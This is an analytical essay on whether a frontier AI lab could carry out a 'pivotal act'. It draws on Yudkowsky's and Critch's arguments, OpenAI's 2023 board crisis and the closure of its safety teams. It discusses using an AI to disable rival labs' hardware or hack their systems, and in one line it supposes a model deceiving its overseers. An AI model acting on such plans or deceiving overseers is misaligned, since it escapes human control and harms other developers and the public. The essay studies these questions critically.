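# What AI labs' conduct under competition shows about the feasibility of a pivotal act

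## What a pivotal act is and what it would require of a lab

A pivotal act is a single action that ends, or drastically lowers, the danger from people who build powerful AI later. In most versions an AI system carries it out. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some researchers in that field expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or beats people at most intellectual work, would kill or permanently disempower humanity if its developers got its goals wrong. If they are right, one careful developer's success does little to reduce the danger, because a careless developer could build AGI with the wrong goals a year later.

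The frontier labs are the handful of companies that train the most capable general models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. They compete for customers, investors and staff. A plan built around a pivotal act needs one of them to get ahead, hold back until its system is safe, and then use the system to stop the others or win their consent. The labs' past conduct gives some evidence about whether one would do this, since they have faced smaller choices between safety and advantage many times since 2022.

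### The definition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit, wrote an entry on the term "pivotal act" in 2015 on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a forum post complaining about misuse of the term, the term spread after MIRI released a set of conversations in 2021, and most people picked it up from context without reading the entry.

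Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". "Pivotal" at first covered catastrophes as well as successes, which left researchers without a separate term for the successes. By late 2021 they had narrowed it to good events that radically change the strategic situation, either by securing success or by making it much more likely.

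The entry also warns against stretching the term. People can claim that almost any useful project has some remote effect on AI risk, and those who want funding have a reason to do so. Arbital illustrates the threshold with a deck of cards that contains a few aces. Each ace is a superintelligence, red for a good outcome and black for a fatal one, and dealing continues until an ace turns up. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is very welcome but not pivotal, and a card that slows the dealing by 1% isn't pivotal either.

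One of the entry's examples is an AI that scans fifty human researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. Each calendar day would give them about 27 years to work on alignment. They might still fail, but they would no longer be in a race. Curing cancer doesn't qualify as a pivotal act, because the race would go on.

Whether a delay counts as a pivotal act is less clear. The forum post objects to using the term for anything that puts AGI off by a few years or decades. A reply to the post sensibly adds that a delay can count if there is a way to use the time. Six years would be enough, for example, if another project needed six years to make AI safe. Pacing, the deliberate slowing of capability growth so that safety work can keep up, is therefore not a pivotal act in itself.

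The definition doesn't strictly require a lab to carry out the pivotal act. Arbital lists a world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technology as a borderline case. In arguments about labs, though, people usually use the term more narrowly, to mean one developer using its AI to stop all the others.

### Why one safe system might not be enough

Yudkowsky made his best-known case for needing such an act in *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect catastrophe that he posted in June 2022. The relevant part of his argument is roughly as follows.

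1. Other developers will catch up with the leader. Suitable chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so weaker and weaker actors become able to build a dangerous system.
2. If the leading developers all refrain, they postpone that moment. They don't remove it unless progress in hardware and software stops across the whole world.
3. A weak and harmless AI doesn't help, because its existence does nothing to stop someone else from building a strong one.
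4. So while only a few actors have AGI, one of them must use it to do something that prevents the rest from building an unaligned system.
5. Any AI able to do that is dangerous to run. If the job needed only a weak system, people could probably do it already without AI. The developers must therefore get alignment right the first time they run a system at that level.

In a September 2021 conversation with fellow AI researcher Richard Ngo, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that, with luck, there would be a period of three months to two years in which very few actors had AGI.

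Yudkowsky's stock example is an AI that builds self-replicating nanomachines and uses them to melt every GPU in the world. Labs train and run their models on these chips, so rivals couldn't continue without them. He doesn't propose doing this because, as he explained to Ngo, the machines would have to operate in the open world among endless complications, which makes it needlessly hard to align an AI for the task. He had an easier act in mind but didn't name it, because it was also far outside what politics would tolerate. He uses the GPU example to show roughly how much power the real act would take and how unacceptable it would sound. It also lets him tell anyone outraged by the idea that he isn't planning to do it.

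Training a frontier model costs far more than it did in 2022, which has kept the number of developers at the frontier small. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument less than it seems to, because his claim is about how long others need to match a fixed level of capability, and doing that gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. The fourth step is more open to dispute because it assumes that the protection has to come from one of the few actors with AGI, and through a single act.

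Yudkowsky doesn't think good conduct by labs would be enough. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, also from 2021, a participant asked whether his pessimism was mainly technical or social, and he answered that it was technical. In his view, even a handful of cooperating projects, or of major governments unwilling to risk nuclear war, could not stop somebody else from building AGI a few months or years later. A good record would therefore remove only one of several obstacles, and a bad record would be more informative because the plan needs every condition to hold.

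### Two alternatives

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, agrees in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the world lets unsafe projects continue, one of them probably will. But he denies that the first lab to succeed must therefore build weapons against its rivals' hardware. He argues that long before AGI, a lab will have surprising capabilities it can show to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and that those outsiders can help with regulation. He also thinks that a lab makes its rivals more frightened and reckless merely by intending a pivotal act.

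Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch named his alternative a "pivotal process". It has the same result as a pivotal act, but many institutions bring it about and none of them takes a single decisive step. His example is an "AI immune system" made up of a much more secure internet and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that disable any equipment apparently running rogue AI. Several states and companies would separately design, build and install the parts, whereas one institution imposing the whole system would be a pivotal act. Critch argues that a pivotal process is safer and more practical to attempt than a pivotal act, but he doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

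Replying under Critch's essay, Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer on Earth, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that plans sound less frightening when people leave them vague. His criticism of the example is fair, but it is weaker against the general idea, because states already run intrusive inspection regimes for some technologies without a world dictatorship. A reader of Critch's earlier essay raised a more practical worry, pointing out that people turn to pivotal acts because they expect most institutions not to care, and that "humanity should do X" is not a plan.

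Advocates of gradual strengthening want to make the world steadily safer through better safeguards, defences, evaluation and law, rather than seek a decisive outcome at a particular moment. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, answered *AGI Ruin* within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, writing that "No particular act needs to be pivotal" (Christiano, 2022). He argued that aligned AI systems could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and take up the "free energy", or unclaimed resources and openings, that a hostile AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

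The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a more recent version in *AI for AI safety* (2025). He names three things to strengthen: progress in safety methods, the ability to evaluate risk, and what he calls capability restraint, the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. He hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is good enough to improve all three but not yet able to overpower humanity, though he doubts it would last long, if it comes at all. He has since written an essay on restraint, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, in a personal capacity while working at Anthropic.

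Commenters under the forum post on terminology disagreed about whether many small improvements add up. One compared the problem to a nuclear power plant, where safety comes mostly from layers of defence rather than heroics. Another replied that rules of thumb about complex systems are almost no guide to an event as novel as AGI. Much depends on how quickly AI goes from useful to overwhelming. If it takes years, there is time to add layers and learn from failures, but if it takes weeks, whoever is ahead at the start may be the only one able to act.

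Both alternatives also make demands on labs. Carlsmith's version requires restraint, and a pivotal process requires companies and states to coordinate. Only a pivotal act requires a lab that is willing and able to settle the matter alone.

### What the plan asks of a lab

Start with time. Let *L* be the lead: the interval between the first lab's getting a system strong enough for the act and the next developer's getting one. Let *S* be the time the lab needs to make its system trustworthy, and *A* the time it needs to prepare and carry out the act. The plan works only if

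*L* > *S* + *A*.

Yudkowsky's window of three months to two years is a rough, optimistic estimate of *L*. Nobody has a good estimate of *S*, but if alignment is as hard as he believes, *S* could exceed any lead a lab has ever had.

The lab also has to protect its lead from theft. A trained model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the system without paying to train it. A successful theft by a careless or hostile actor cuts *L* to roughly zero. Leaked research ideas have the same effect more slowly, and ideas leak whenever staff move to a competitor.

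Then the lab has to use its lead to work on safety. For the whole of *S*, it would have to avoid selling or strengthening what might be the most valuable product in the world, while investors waited and rivals caught up. Someone must have the authority to enforce that decision. A chief executive doesn't have it if investors can replace them, and neither does a board if the staff can defeat its orders by threatening to leave. The same people must later decide to carry out the pivotal act, which is a different and in some ways worse decision, since it could expose them to criminal charges in most of the countries where they do business.

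A lab's staff would have to carry out the pivotal act. Critch's list of ways to shut rivals down by force includes hacking their systems, sending small robots to destroy hardware, running mass media campaigns and making threats. He argues that a lab preparing for any of these must hire people who can tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. He expects such a team to distrust outsiders, then one another, and to feel pressure to use its technology in a hurry. He adds that a chief executive would have to wonder whether such employees might slip out with a thumb drive and use the AI against the company.

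Finally, a pivotal act requires that no rival or government be able to stop it. Christiano thinks that Yudkowsky badly underestimates how hard it would be to hide the preparations and how strongly governments would respond. How hard this condition is to meet depends on the AI. Another reader of Critch's essay described a trade-off in which a lab with an arbitrarily powerful aligned AI would need nobody's permission, but a lab that could do less by technical means would need more political support.

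These demands conflict. The surest way to gain a lead is to race, and a lab that has raced for years has hired, raised money and made promises with racing in mind. Secrecy protects the lead but makes it harder to earn the trust of governments and rivals, whose consent the lab would need to finish peacefully. Employees independent enough to refuse an unsafe release may also refuse to sabotage another company.

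### The operational adequacy standard

The most explicit attempt to say what a fit project would look like is Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. He wrote it in 2017, and MIRI released it nearly unedited five years later. The dimensions, in plain terms, are these:

- Trustworthy command: the people in charge have sound aims and judgement, and the power to act on them when owners or outsiders want something else.
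- Research closure: the project can keep dangerous discoveries to itself, including from most of its own staff if need be.
- Strong operational security: spies, criminals and disgruntled employees can't steal its code, weights or plans.
- Commitment to the common good: the project means to use AGI for everyone's benefit, and its private interests give way when the two conflict.
- Alignment mindset: developers assume that a design will fail in ways they haven't thought of, and they put alignment work ahead of other goals.
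- Requisite resources: the project has the money, computing power and talent to stay in front while it does all this.

A summary of MIRI's strategy, also from 2017 and quoted by Rob Bensinger of MIRI in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, shows where the standard fits. MIRI reasoned backwards from a good long-term future. Humanity would need a stable period in which to think, and the period of acute risk would have to end first. MIRI thought the most likely way to end it was for an adequate project to use a limited AGI for a small set of engineering tasks. The project would need a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety, and its developers would need to be able to explain what all the advanced computation in their system was for. MIRI did not believe that any project then met all the conditions.

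This standard is strict, and parts of it reflect MIRI's view that alignment is extremely hard. Someone who thinks alignment is easier could accept less on mindset and resources, but a lab needs command, closure and security to keep a lead and use it, however easy alignment turns out to be. The list also reflects the period when Yudkowsky wrote it, when OpenAI was a nonprofit with nothing to sell and Anthropic and xAI did not exist. It has no separate heading for the influence of revenue on a lab's leaders, which now looks like the most obvious threat to trustworthy command.

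### What to look for in the labs' conduct

No lab has yet been in the position the plan describes, so the evidence has to come from smaller decisions. The relevant kinds of behaviour are restraint, coordination and unilateral decisive action.

| Behaviour | Counts for it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint: a lab delays or gives up training, internal use or release for safety reasons, at a cost to itself | The lab holds back while rivals advance, and loses revenue, staff or standing by it | The lab cuts testing short to meet a date, or loosens a safety rule once the rule starts to bind |
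| Coordination: rivals or governments jointly accept limits that each would be reluctant to accept alone | Competitors accept the same binding limit, let others check on them, and keep to it when cheating would pay | Joint statements change nothing, or a lab drops a promise because its rivals never made one |
| Unilateral decisive action: one lab uses its AI to stop rivals or settle the danger without their consent | A lab plans or builds the means to do this, and its leaders, staff and security look equal to it | Leaders rule it out and bind themselves, staff refuse, secrets leak, leads vanish, or a state steps in |

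The more a lab gives up by holding back, the more its restraint shows. Shelving a model it couldn't have sold at a profit shows very little. Giving up a three-month lead over its closest competitor shows more, although that sacrifice is still tiny beside the one a pivotal act would demand. Small acts of restraint are therefore weak evidence that a lab would hold back when it mattered most, while a failure to make small sacrifices is fairly strong evidence that it wouldn't make large ones. Such a lab might still make a large sacrifice if its leaders came to see the danger as immediate, but people who study the labs disagree about how likely that is.

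Evidence about unilateral action will mostly be indirect. Critch observed in 2022 that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not seem to espouse the idea, but this is not decisive, since a lab with such a plan would have strong reason to hide it. It is more useful to ask whether a lab could carry out such a plan, which would require a lasting lead, secure model weights, a firm chain of command and staff who would go along.

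Some conduct fits two rows of the table. A lab that withholds its strongest model from the public but keeps using it for its own research may be showing restraint or building a private lead, and outsiders may not be able to tell which. How the lab uses the model internally and whom it allows to observe that use are then better evidence than its decision not to release the model.

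## OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night he had been reinstated, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving. Dismissing a chief executive is very different from a pivotal act, but it tested whether a lab's board could enforce an unpopular decision, a power OpenAI had gone to unusual lengths to give its board.

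### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital, and capped investors' returns. The nonprofit's board governed both. Its directors owed their duty to the mission rather than to investors, and most of them were independent and held no equity (OpenAI, 2023). They could remove the chief executive without anyone's permission (Confino, 2023). Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, later testified that she had understood the organisation to be "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

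The company still needed investors, above all Microsoft. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from co-founder Elon Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. It reported that Microsoft's first $1 billion, in 2019, was 85% of what OpenAI's outside partners had contributed. That gave Microsoft an effective veto over mergers, dissolution and changes to OpenAI's structure, and the same deal made it the exclusive supplier of cloud computing. Microsoft had no seat on the board and no vote on who ran the company, but its money influenced what people at OpenAI worked towards. Mira Murati, a senior executive who later became chief technology officer, wrote in her 2022 notes that the goal people cited most was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Microsoft wanted to see that revenue before investing as much as $10 billion more.

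The board was also poorly informed. McCauley and another independent director, Helen Toner, learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. Altman responded that he regarded it as a research preview of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but the two directors still had no chance to stop the release beforehand.

### The five days

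By November 2023 the board had six members: Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors. The independent directors were McCauley; Toner, who worked at Georgetown University; and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Sutskever and the three independent directors decided to remove Altman. On Thursday evening they told Murati that she would be interim chief executive, which gave her less than a day to prepare.

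The board told Altman he was fired at noon on Friday and published its statement at once. Murati had told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, only minutes earlier. The board's stated reason was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered it in carrying out its responsibilities, but it gave no examples. It also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay on as an employee, but he and Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, quit within hours.

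On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers drew up the papers within hours for a new subsidiary that could take in OpenAI's staff, ready to file on Monday morning. Nadella later put the cost of absorbing the team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match the pay and unvested shares they stood to lose. Atkins (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* that Nadella acknowledged at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that he had offered up to $29 billion.

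Murati spent her weekend in charge trying to bring Altman back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, and Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. Shear also resisted the board, threatening to resign unless it showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

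On Monday around 500 employees signed a letter telling the directors to resign and reinstate Altman, and by the afternoon more than 700 had signed (Engadget, *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*). By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees had signed, or 97% (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). The signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" (InformationWeek, *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*) and threatened to leave for Microsoft. Sutskever signed too, after publicly apologising for his part in the dismissal. Investors were looking for legal means to force the board to give in, rival companies were trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers, and some of its customers were contacting Anthropic.

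Altman spent Tuesday negotiating his return, and he texted Microsoft's executives possible names for a new board. An unredacted version of the exchange came out at the trial. GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’* takes its title from what Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, replied about Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he had objected to her and one other candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He added that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored him. The economist Larry Summers joined the board even though Microsoft's president thought him too risky.

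That night OpenAI announced Altman's return under a board of Summers, D'Angelo and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left. The terms partly favoured the old directors, since D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman stayed off the board for the time being, and there would be a review of his dismissal. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat. It had pushed for the seat after the dismissal and gave it up the following July, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024). In a message OpenAI published on 29 November, Altman told staff that the company had not lost a single employee or customer.

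### Why the board did it

The old board refused to give specific reasons for firing Sam Altman, as PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* noted at the time. Most of the later evidence is against the natural guess that a new model had alarmed the directors.

The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, they concluded that Altman's firing resulted from a loss of trust between him and the previous board, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. They found that the previous board had acted within its broad discretion, but hastily, without warning key stakeholders, holding a full inquiry, or letting Altman respond.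 They also found that his conduct did not require the board to remove him.

OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the two directors who oversaw the review, Taylor and Summers, had joined the board on Altman's proposal. The summary is therefore not neutral, but it isn't a whitewash either. WilmerHale judged the old board's public statement accurate, and Taylor told reporters that the review found the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

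Toner's account is compatible with the lawyers' conclusion. She had given part of it on a podcast in 2024, before the jury watched her recorded testimony (Lopatto, 2026). She described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*), which concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She also cited complaints from two of his senior managers and what she called his manipulation of board processes, in testimony quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. Altman denied on the stand that he was dishonest.

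Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024, gave the most detailed account when Musk's lawyers questioned him under oath in October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with him. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo. He opened it by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting his executives against one another. He sent the memo using a form of disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati, and Sutskever testified that it hadn't occurred to him to check her claims with the other people involved. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

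Safety did play some part. In his memo, Sutskever alleged that Altman had misled Murati over whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go through an internal safety review, although he admitted in the deposition that he knew of this only secondhand. The deployment of GPT-4 in India was another of the board's red flags, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Directors who can't trust what they hear about safety reviews have a safety problem, but no one has produced evidence that the board believed a particular system was too dangerous to build or release.

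In the deposition, Sutskever also described a proposal for Anthropic to merge with its rival OpenAI and take over its leadership, which OpenAI's directors discussed on a call with Anthropic's leaders over the weekend of the crisis. Sutskever was unhappy about the proposal. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all, and that the talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Toner disputed his account, writing that she had not arranged the call and did not remember the other directors supporting a merger, the Marketing AI Institute reported. Sutskever confirmed at the trial that the meeting took place, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

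A merger would have been a kind of coordination, since it would have left one fewer competitor at the frontier, and OpenAI's charter already promised to assist a rival in some circumstances. But the directors were discussing it while their own staff were in revolt, so the talks are weak evidence of what two stable companies might agree to.

Much of this evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that he had sued too late, and did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims, DW reported. The testimony deserves some skepticism because Musk runs a competitor, his lawyers chose many of the documents that became public, and Sutskever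 told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion.

### The board's powers after 2025

OpenAI completed a restructuring on 28 October 2025. A large investment led by SoftBank depended on the restructuring, which needed Microsoft's approval because Microsoft still had its veto from 2019. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that has a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the corporation, and Microsoft holds 27%.

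Taylor testified that the nonprofit's board still controls both the foundation and the company, under terms that the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. In practice, though, the board has become harder to tell apart from the company it oversees. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that all but one of the nonprofit's eight directors also sit on the company's board. The exception is Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the safety committee. Microsoft's lawyer put the current value of the foundation's stake at $200 billion, so a long halt to development could also cost the charity a great deal of money.

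The board also lost the power to deny Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, any right to later models by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI. An independent panel must now make any such declaration, and Microsoft keeps its rights to the technology through 2032 whether or not the panel makes one.

### Was the board powerless or only unprepared?

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they lost because most of OpenAI's value depended on employees who could leave. If the employees had scattered to other companies, they would have given up their unvested shares and their work together. Microsoft's offer spared them most of that loss and made it believable that they would leave as a group. Altman described the result accurately in remarks quoted in California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. He said the board had the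 legal ability to fire him, but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure of its own.

Refusing to reinstate Altman would probably not have let the board stop the research. Microsoft had the computers and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. Nadella had said in an interview that Microsoft was below, above and around OpenAI, and he told the court he had meant that the technology would not disappear if OpenAI imploded. According to Sutskever, when executives warned the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied to the effect that this would be consistent with the mission. She was right in principle, since a charity set up to make AGI safe might have to sacrifice the company it owns. But if the board had let OpenAI collapse in November 2023, the same people would probably have done much the same work at Microsoft, outside the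 board's control.

Someone more hopeful about boards could argue that this one was unprepared. It asked the staff to accept the loss of a popular leader for a reason it would not explain, even to the interim chief executive it had just appointed. Nadella couldn't get a clear answer either, and called the affair "amateur city". Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. If the directors had shown the staff test results in which a new model deceived its overseers, some of the 747 might have taken the board's side. Sutskever said that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would be right, though this was not such a case.

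This is a fair objection, but the directors would have struggled to prepare better. To win over the staff and Microsoft in advance, they would have had to reveal their plan, and Sutskever expected Altman to block it if he heard of it. Other boards that want to overrule a powerful chief executive will face the same choice between building support and keeping the plan secret.

The board also lost over a fairly small change, since Murati would have continued the same research and products. A halt on safety grounds would have cost the employees and investors more, and the evidence for it might have been ambiguous or too sensitive to show to 770 people.

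The behaviour of the board's own allies is more worrying. Murati had supplied the screenshots and repeated her criticisms of Altman at the trial, but she also testified that she had been "concerned about the company completely blowing up" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for a year but changed sides within days. According to the Observer, he called his reversal a "Hail Mary" and said he had felt that the company would otherwise be destroyed. Both backed down because the company might not survive, not because they had decided that the complaints were false. A serious safety halt could put people who agreed with it under the same pressure.

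The crisis is therefore strong evidence that legal authority alone can't hold a lab to a decision its staff and backers reject. It is much weaker evidence about a halt prompted by a visible danger, which no lab's board has tried to impose against such opposition. Such a halt might succeed if senior researchers supported it from the start and the suppliers of computing power agreed not to hire the dissenters, but a board has no legal power to compel either.

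### What this implies for a pivotal act

Trustworthy command is the first requirement in Yudkowsky's standard for an adequate project. OpenAI's board had the legal power to command the company but lost it within five days. Altman, nearly all of his employees and Microsoft, acting together, turned out to have that power.

A decision that those three wanted might have gone through quickly, with few checks. The crisis is therefore strong evidence against the feasibility of a pivotal act that a board imposes on an unwilling company, and weaker evidence against one that a popular chief executive leads. But the employees united behind Altman when that protected their jobs, their shares and their work. Holding back the company's best system for months or years would threaten all of these, and an attack on rivals would add the risk of prosecution. Nothing in the employees' conduct suggests that they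 would have been as united behind either plan.

Microsoft's role in the crisis shows that a lab depends on whoever supplies the computers that run its AI. Nadella said the worst outcome for him would have been OpenAI's people going to a competitor. That is an ordinary commercial motive, and it gives a supplier little reason to support a long pause or a secret operation. OpenAI has since spread its purchases across several suppliers, including a $38 billion agreement with Amazon. No single supplier now has as much power over OpenAI as Microsoft had in 2023, but more companies have a financial stake in its growth.

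The directors kept their plan from Microsoft until minutes before they acted, so they had almost no allies by Friday evening. A lab preparing a pivotal act would have to keep a much larger secret from many more people, and would need some of them to cooperate as soon as the secret came out.

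## Safety teams, broken promises and resignations

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees overturned a board decision by threatening to leave together. Researchers could in principle use the same threat to make a lab slow down or keep its safety promises. Researchers have since quit OpenAI and Anthropic over safety, but mostly one at a time. Several came from teams that OpenAI had set up to deal with the dangers of advanced AI and later closed.

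### The promise of computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led it. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) they admitted that they had no way to steer such a system, because existing methods rely on people judging an AI's output, and people can't reliably judge something much smarter than they are. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and run it on a vast scale.

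That would take a lot of chips, so OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never got the chips. About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it received far less than 20% through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

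Whether this broke the promise depends partly on what the promise meant. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether OpenAI meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the last year. If it meant the last of these, OpenAI still had time to deliver when it closed the team. OpenAI had also pledged the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and it expected other teams to contribute, so one team's allocation could understate the total. But these charitable readings seem strained. OpenAI had called the Superalignment team its main bet, and it gave Kahn no figures to show that other teams had made up the difference.

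The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of what it acquired later. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's capacity doubled every year. If the first year's capacity is 1, the total over four years is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15. A fifth of the original capacity in each of the four years adds up to 0.8, or about 5% of that total. If the promise is read as 5% of the original capacity each year, it adds up to 0.2, or a little over 1%.

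OpenAI apparently failed to make this sacrifice, even though it was self-imposed, publicly announced and far smaller than the one a pivotal act would require.

Leike gave his reasons on X, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman and Brockman thanked him and agreed that safety work had to improve with each new model. They wanted that work to focus on rigorously testing models under development, with less theoretical work on making future ones safe.

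That is a disagreement about method, and people can hold either view in good faith. Their approach also took less away from OpenAI's products, since testing a model before launch helps the product, while research on systems that don't exist yet competes with products for chips.

Sutskever had not gone back to work after the board crisis. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of chips got worse after the crisis, though another said the problem had been there from the start. Sutskever had been the only member with enough standing inside the company to win an argument about chips. The board's defeat therefore probably deprived the team of some of its budget as well as its best-placed advocate.

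### The exit agreements

OpenAI made departing employees sign an agreement never to criticise the company. If they did, or even acknowledged that this clause existed, OpenAI could take back their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Employees had also heard that they would lose the shares if they refused to sign.

The news site Vox exposed these terms in May 2024. Altman replied that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed", and that OpenAI had never used it to take anyone's shares. He said the company was correcting its exit paperwork and invited former employees worried about an agreement they had signed to come to him and have it changed.

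The clause could have silenced people even if OpenAI never enforced it, since nobody leaving the company could be sure of that. Some of Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their equity. Silence from people who left before mid-2024 is therefore poor evidence that they were content.

### Two more closures

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on "AGI readiness", left in October 2024, writing that his research would have more impact outside the company. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, described the job of Brundage's team as thinking about policies to help both OpenAI and society at large. OpenAI disbanded the team and divided its members among other departments.

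At about the same time, OpenAI set up a Mission Alignment team, which lasted sixteen months and was the third such team to close in less than two years. According to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a history of the company on a personal website, OpenAI confirmed in February 2026 that it had disbanded the team and given its leader, Joshua Achiam, a new post.

Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work. Some former Superalignment researchers moved to teams where they could continue similar projects, and a safety researcher who works alongside the people building a product may have more influence over it than one in a separate department. But each closure removed a group whose leader could argue for long-term safety when managers were dividing up money and chips. The safety and security committee that OpenAI created in May 2024 didn't replace the lost research capacity, because its role was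 to make recommendations.

### The resignations of 2026

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start a lab that they presented as more careful, and for several years departing researchers aimed most of their public criticism at OpenAI. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". The letter is hard to use as evidence about Anthropic, because he gave no specific reason for leaving, was proud of his work there, and blamed a series of connected crises, including bioterrorism, as well as AI, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. He came closest to a complaint when he said that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*.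 In the same week Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought could be used to manipulate users.

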